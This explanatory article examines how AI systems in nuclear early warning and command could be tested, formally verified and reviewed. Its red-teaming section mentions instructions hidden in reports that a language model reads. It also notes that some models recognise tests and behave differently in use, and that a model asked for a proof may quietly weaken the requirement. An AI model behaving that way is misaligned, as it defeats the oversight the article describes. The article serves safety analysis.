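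### How many quiet days are enough?

Suppose a government wants warning software that raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in a million, and tests it by switching it on and waiting. If *p* is the chance of a false alarm on any day, and the days are independent, the chance of *n* quiet days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of *p* that would give such a long quiet run only a 5% chance:

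(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* days without a false alarm, a government can be 95% confident that the daily false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million days without a false alarm, or 8,200 years. A single false alarm during the test would raise this to about 13,000 years.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
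|---|---|
| Detects at least 99% of attacks | About 300 attacks |
| Detects at least 99.9% of attacks | About 3,000 attacks |
| False alarms on fewer than one day in 10,000 | About 30,000 days (82 years) |
| False alarms on fewer than one day in a million | About 3 million days (8,200 years) |

The detection targets look much easier to verify, but the tests would have to rely entirely on simulated attacks. Running 1,000 copies of the software for eight years wouldn't solve the false alarm problem, because all the copies would be monitoring the same sky and an unusual event would cause a false alarm in all of them or none.

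Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty, which Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discusses in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Human drivers have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour. Showing that a car is 1,000 times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years, and any change to the car's software would restart the count. Similarly, developers who retrain a warning model every year would never have more than a year of live evidence for the current version. Even a full year without a false alarm could only show that the model raises them less than about once in 120 days.

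War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, measured across hundreds of reactors. A country has only one nuclear command system, and a new neural network has no failure history, so nobody could confirm by observation that a system met the ceiling. A ceiling would still be useful because designers would have to explain where their numbers came from.

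### What simulation adds

A simulator can run through millions of days in a week and include events that nobody can stage, such as an attack by 300 missiles on a damaged radar network. Engineers can also simulate rare events more often than they occur. If sunlight and clouds align in a way that could cause a false alarm on one day in 10,000, engineers can simulate that alignment on every second day, then give those days less weight when they calculate the overall false alarm rate.

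The results depend on what the engineers put into the simulator. A model may learn quirks of the simulator that don't exist in reality, which Fishberg compares to a pilot who excels in a flight simulator but not in a cockpit. The simulator may also omit something real, such as an atmospheric effect that occurs once every ten years. If that effect triggers a false alarm half the time, the software will raise one about every 20 years, or on one day in 7,300, even if it has passed 3 million simulated days without an error.

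Engineers can look for such omissions by running new software on live sensor data beside the old system, without letting anyone act on its output. They can also replay recordings of past false alarms. Each recording is a fair test only once, because developers who have seen it can train the model to handle it. Testers should therefore keep some recordings secret, as the Air Force's independent teams do with their tests of launch software.

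### Proving that ordinary software is correct

Formal verification can replace some of this testing with mathematical proof. Fishberg compares it to building a bridge. Engineers calculate from the properties of steel and concrete that the bridge will carry a certain load, rather than piling weight on the finished bridge to see whether it collapses. They then inspect it to make sure the real materials match the calculation.

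A computer can check every possible state of a small program. A launch console with 20 on-off settings has about a million combinations, so software can check each one and confirm that none sends a launch command without both officers' keys. Larger programs have too many combinations to check one by one, so engineers instead choose a condition that must always be true, such as "the launch signal is off unless both keys are turned". They prove that it is true when the program starts and that no instruction can make it false, so it stays true however long the program runs.

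The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. Australian researchers announced a proof of its correctness in 2009. The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools. DARPA later had engineers install seL4 on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. Professional hackers were given control of one part of the helicopter's computer but couldn't get from there to the flight controls.

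Proofs can also reduce the testing needed when equipment changes. If a proof assumes that a sensor's error stays below a limit, engineers who replace the sensor only need to check that the new one meets that limit. But a proof no longer applies if one of its assumptions is false. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the processor works as its manual describes.

### Proving something about a neural network

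A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, so engineers can work out limits on its output. Imagine a tiny network that receives the brightness of a heat source, *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates

*h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*y* = 1 − 3*h*

where *y* is its score for "harmless". The engineers know that sources with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 are harmless, and require the score to stay at or above 0.3 for all of them.

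1. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. The "max" step replaces any negative number with zero, so *h* lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. Three times *h* lies between 0 and 0.6, so *y* lies between 0.4 and 1.

The score therefore can't fall below 0.3 for any brightness in the range, including the infinitely many values that nobody has tested. If the engineers had required a score of at least 0.5, the calculation would have led them to a case that fails, because a brightness of 0.6 gives a score of 0.4.

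Larger networks are harder to check because these limits can be too cautious. Suppose the network had a second neuron, *k*, identical to *h*, and calculated *y* = 1 − 3*h* + 3*k*. The two neurons cancel out, so *y* is always 1. But a tool that calculates the limits for each neuron separately will show only that *y* lies between 0.4 and 1.6, which doesn't prove that it stays above 0.5. The tool can get tighter limits by separating the case where the neurons are off (*x* below 0.5) from the case where they are on. With 300 independent neurons, however, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Modern tools can rule out huge groups of cases at once, but they still run out of time on many problems.

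Researchers can prove that some small neural networks meet useful requirements. ACAS Xu, an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved that most of these networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed.

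Verification tools have since verified image classifiers with more than 100 million weights, but only against much weaker requirements. Typically, the proof shows that tiny changes to the pixels of one picture will not change the network's answer, and each new picture needs its own proof. In missile warning, a passing cloud or a decoy would change thousands of pixels by large amounts, which no such proof covers. Large language models are even further beyond what these tools can verify, since the biggest open ones have about a trillion weights.

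Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In results published up to 2025 on a standard set of small photographs, the best of these networks classified just over half of the unaltered pictures correctly, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly. When every pixel could change by up to 3%, the easier-to-verify networks were provably right on only about a third of the pictures.

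In 2026, certification is realistic for a small network that combines a few measurements, such as speed, height and brightness, but not for one that interprets raw infrared images.

### Can AI write the proofs?

AI has made proofs about ordinary software much more practical. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Engineers have to trust the checker but not the author of the proof, so even a language model that an enemy has tampered with can write the proof. Few other uses of AI around nuclear weapons have this advantage.

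AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs of very difficult mathematics, and the same skills should greatly reduce the work of verifying a program like seL4, which took 20 person-years. They could save even more work on maintenance, because every security patch can break an existing proof. If a model could repair the proof overnight, operators would have one less reason to leave known flaws in nuclear equipment.

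People still have to write the requirement and understand it. A model that can't prove the requirement may prove a weaker one, or add an assumption that makes the problem easy, such as "no message arrives damaged". The team should settle the requirement and the permitted assumptions before the model starts, and use software to reject any proof that changes them.

AI helps less with proofs about neural networks, because the networks do not meet many of the requirements that engineers would like to prove. For example, researchers can usually find small changes to an image that cause an ordinary classifier to mislabel it, and where such a change exists, engineers cannot prove that the classifier will label the changed image correctly.

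### When the requirement is wrong

A correct proof of the wrong requirement can be dangerous because it gives people a good reason to stop looking for errors. In 2005, researchers proved that the message exchange that sets up a secure Wi-Fi connection keeps the encryption key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could trick a device into installing the same key twice and then read some of its traffic. The proof was still correct because the key stayed secret, but the requirement had not covered when a device should install the key.

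An early-warning system failed in a similar way in October 1960, when a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon and reported a missile attack. Its designers had not required it to reject echoes from an object about 240,000 miles away. Even a valid proof that the system met all its requirements would not have prevented the false alarm.

Several groups should therefore write and criticise the requirements, including officers who have handled strange signals. They can also ask what the software would have done in every past false alarm. This would catch a repeat of a known error, such as radar mistaking the Moon for an attack, but not an error caused by something nobody has seen yet.

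### Six levels of automation

Fishberg wants policymakers to stop discussing "AI" in nuclear command as if it were one thing. He proposes six levels, adapted from the car industry's levels for automated driving.

| Level | What the software does | Fishberg's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raises an alert when sensor readings cross a set threshold | Well understood after decades of use |
| 1 | Uses machine learning to find more complex patterns in sensor readings | Strong guarantees are possible, but certification methods are new |
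| 2 | Searches and summarises large amounts of information | May distort an officer's picture of events |
| 3 | Recommends actions, using information from an officer | May distort what the officer decides to do |
| 4 | Gathers information and recommends actions, which a person approves | The person may become a rubber stamp |
| 5 | Runs the whole process, including launch | Unexpected behaviour could cause a nuclear launch |

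Fishberg argues that formal verification can give strong guarantees at Level 1 because sensor tasks involve numbers and measurable limits. From Level 2 up, the software handles open-ended language, and nobody can write "fair" or "unbiased" as a mathematical requirement. At these levels, he would rely on explanations, independent audits and competing analysts, and he thinks confidence in such systems is rightly low for now.

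He is right about language models, since nobody can define a good summary of a crisis mathematically. His claim about sensors is weaker. It is partly true by definition, because he defines Level 1 by the ability to give strong guarantees, which excludes any sensor network that nobody could verify. And a requirement such as "recognise missiles and ignore clouds" has the same problem as "summarise fairly", because nobody can describe every possible cloud in numbers.

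Fishberg also cites a theorem about bias that applies to sensors as well as language. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of missile launches and wrongly flags 1% of other heat sources. At a test range where one source in ten is a launch, about 91% of its alarms are correct. At a missile base where one source in 1,000 is a launch, only about 8% are correct. The theorem shows that an imperfect classifier can't have the same error rates at both sites and also make alarms equally trustworthy at both. Fishberg answers that designers can set an acceptable limit on errors for each group. This works for both sensors and language whenever people can agree on a number.

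Some narrow guarantees are also possible for language. A short program can confirm that every quotation in an AI summary appears word for word in the cited report. This rules out invented quotations, though it doesn't show that the summary is balanced. The useful distinction is between requirements that engineers can state exactly and those they can't. Most of Fishberg's levels include both kinds.

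The levels are also a poor guide to danger. A false alarm at Level 1 could reach the president within minutes, while a bad Level 2 summary of spare parts might only delay a repair. Experts disagree about early warning because they have different software in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a February 2025 workshop counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses, but they were thinking of older rule-based software that combines data. They considered AI most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can check the results. Machine learning for missile warning falls short on most of these conditions.

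### From one program to the whole system

A safe program can still be part of an unsafe system, so hazard analysis looks for dangerous combinations of equipment, software and people. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed one common method, the fault tree, in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman launch control system. Analysts start with a disaster and work backwards, asking at each step which events would be enough on their own to cause the failure and which would have to happen together.

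For example, suppose the disaster is a false warning of attack reaching the president. This requires a false signal and an officer who fails to catch it. If sensor faults and message faults each produce one false signal a year, and the officer misses one in 1,000, the president will receive a false warning about once in 500 years. Now suppose a new AI display repeats false signals in convincing summaries, and the officer misses one in ten. The president will then receive a false warning about once in five years, although the sensors and messages are as reliable as before. An evaluation of the AI display alone would not reveal this increase.

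Fault trees are less useful for analysing accidents in which no component fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis for such cases. Analysts list each important action, such as issuing a warning or disconnecting a network. They then ask how it could cause harm if someone took it wrongly, failed to take it, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. Leveson reports that when analysts applied an early version of the method to the American missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that officials delayed the system's deployment and testing for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended.

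This approach would suit a system like the one behind the strike on the school in Minab, where some staff expected the software to flag old intelligence but nobody had set it up to do so. An analyst who asked who checks the date of the intelligence, and what happens if they don't, might have found the gap. But the method depends on analysts who know how people actually do the work, and few outsiders have the clearance to learn this about nuclear command.

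Engineers cannot test everything in computer simulations. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but not sufficient.

### Attacking the system on purpose

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or software look for failures as an enemy would. This is more efficient than waiting for errors, because a good attacker searches where errors are most likely. A red team might feed a warning model carefully altered sensor data, hide instructions in a report that a language model will read, or flood officers with false alarms before a real one.

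A red team that finds no flaws may not be skilled enough to find them. A government can estimate how many flaws a team has missed by hiring a second team to search independently. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. If both teams had found only two of the same flaws, the estimate would be 150. The true total is probably higher in both cases, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

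Some language models can recognise that they are in a test and may behave differently in real use. Testers can make exercises more realistic and compare the results with logs from everyday work, but they can't stage a convincing nuclear crisis during that work.

Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard set of tests for American systems:

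- Evaluators would measure how often a model invents facts, using data like those it will see in service, which may be secret.
- Operators would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, so that evaluators could see how much they rely on it.
- A red team would try a range of known attacks on both the system and its operators.

Five defence and nuclear organisations would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior officials that coordinates the weapons programme and lacks AI specialists.

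Testing people and software together is the proposal's greatest strength, since a model's error rate alone is a poor predictor of what a tired officer will do with its advice. But the proposal sets no pass marks, so two evaluators could see the same results and disagree about whether to approve the system. It also gives Strategic Command a leading role in assessing tools that its own staff will use. A separate body with the power to reject a tool would be more credible.

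*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that the Pentagon should approve models only for specific uses and never declare one generally safe for government. It cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous verification and realistic tests for autonomous weapons. That is a good standard to borrow for programs that summarise warnings, although the directive was written for weapons.

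Approval for one use can also spread informally to others. A tool that predicts which missile parts will fail might start to supply figures for how many missiles are ready, and planners might then use those figures to choose between strike options. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of more than 60 people, recommends firebreaks against this "function creep". An agency would need a new review, tests and authorisation before moving a support tool into a more dangerous role.

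Before any of these tests, a government should ask whether something other than AI could do the job, a question raised in the organisation's 2025 report. If the aim is to give the president more time, a better-protected command post or a change in launch policy might achieve it with less risk. The 2025 workshop participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for this comparison.

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a menu of specific safeguards. The partners plan to try out their proposals in tabletop exercises for the American system, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work elsewhere. The project description gives no results, so it is too early to say which safeguards performed well. Tabletop exercises can show whether officials find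 a rule workable, but they can't show whether the software behind it works.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led one in the early 1990s. Later that decade, the US Navy changed its missile submarines so that crews needed a code from outside the submarine to launch.

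Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for 2022. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the review was to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, the command system and the systems that detect and assess attacks. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

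In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group that had pressed for the review, argued that AI requires a new generation of fail-safe reviews. Its article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions three assumptions that may have guided earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test new technology adequately. It also points out that AI is entering the work around nuclear command, such as intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. A review limited to launch equipment would miss most of these uses.

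The argument is strong, partly because AI changes so quickly. The American reviewers finished before today's models existed. A review that covers AI would need an inventory of every model that can influence a nuclear decision, including those that analysts use informally. It would also need a rule for when to repeat the review, such as whenever a developer replaces a model or an agency gives it a new task. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm the few people with the right skills and clearances, so automatic tests would have to handle most updates.

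An independent review can find problems that the people who run a system have stopped noticing or would rather not report. But a government can ignore the review's advice, and outsiders can't easily tell, because the detailed findings are usually secret. Congress or another oversight body could require the military to answer each recommendation by a set date.

Unlike arms control, a fail-safe review doesn't need another country's agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan to encourage reviews there. Each government could make everyone safer even if it kept its findings secret.

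### Could a state prove a safeguard to a rival?

A government might also want to show a rival that its missiles can't launch without a human decision. Otherwise, the rival would have to trust the government's word or assume that the missiles could launch automatically. But the government can't hand over its launch software, because the rival would search it for flaws.

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Bob, who is colour-blind. Bob puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Alice could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Bob can be confident that the colours differ, but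 he still doesn't know which ball is red.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied this idea to nuclear warheads, so that an inspector could confirm a warhead is genuine without learning its design. The owner secretly preloads a set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern that neutrons would make after passing through a genuine warhead. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns add up to the same count at every detector, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on the warhead and which on a trusted reference, so the owner can't rig them without risking getting caught. Researchers later demonstrated a version of the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

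A government could give its rival a hash of its launch software, then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the program matching that hash meets an agreed requirement, such as two human actions before launch, without revealing the code. Some of the necessary tools exist. In 2024, Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built a system for showing that someone has a valid machine-checked proof of a theorem without revealing the proof, although it could handle only a minority of the theorems in a large mathematics library. The same year, other researchers used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a language model with 13 billion weights had calculated an answer correctly, while keeping the weights secret. Each proof took up to 15 minutes to produce.

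Even the requirement may reveal sensitive information. If a government proves that a launch needs votes from two of five crews, its rival learns that it must stop four crews to prevent a launch. A vaguer requirement would be safer to share but less reassuring.

The greater difficulty is that a zero-knowledge proof applies only to the program whose hash the rival has. The proof would remain valid even if the government installed a different program on its missiles, or kept a second computer in a bunker that could send the same orders. To rule out a hidden system, the rival would have to examine every computer with a route to a launcher and know that it had found them all. A tamper-resistant chip could report which program its computer is running, but it couldn't reveal a computer that the inspectors had never seen. The government would also be reluctant to put a chip that its rival had approved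 near its missiles.

AI is harder for arms inspectors to check than nuclear material. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can measure how much a country has. In a paper for the 2026 roundtable, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda explains that computing power offers no similar threshold for dangerous AI. Automatic launch is even harder to check for because the program could be very simple, as the Soviet Union showed when it built Perimeter with 1980s computers.

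Current diplomacy doesn't attempt this kind of proof. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and create a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither includes any means of verification and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that nuclear states could also hold technical talks on automated firebreaks.

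Such talks can be useful even if neither side can check what the other does afterwards. In December 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton gave a public speech about the new coded locks on American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to build its own. Revealing that the American locks existed didn't help anyone open them, and a lock on a Soviet weapon would protect Americans even though Washington had no way to inspect it.
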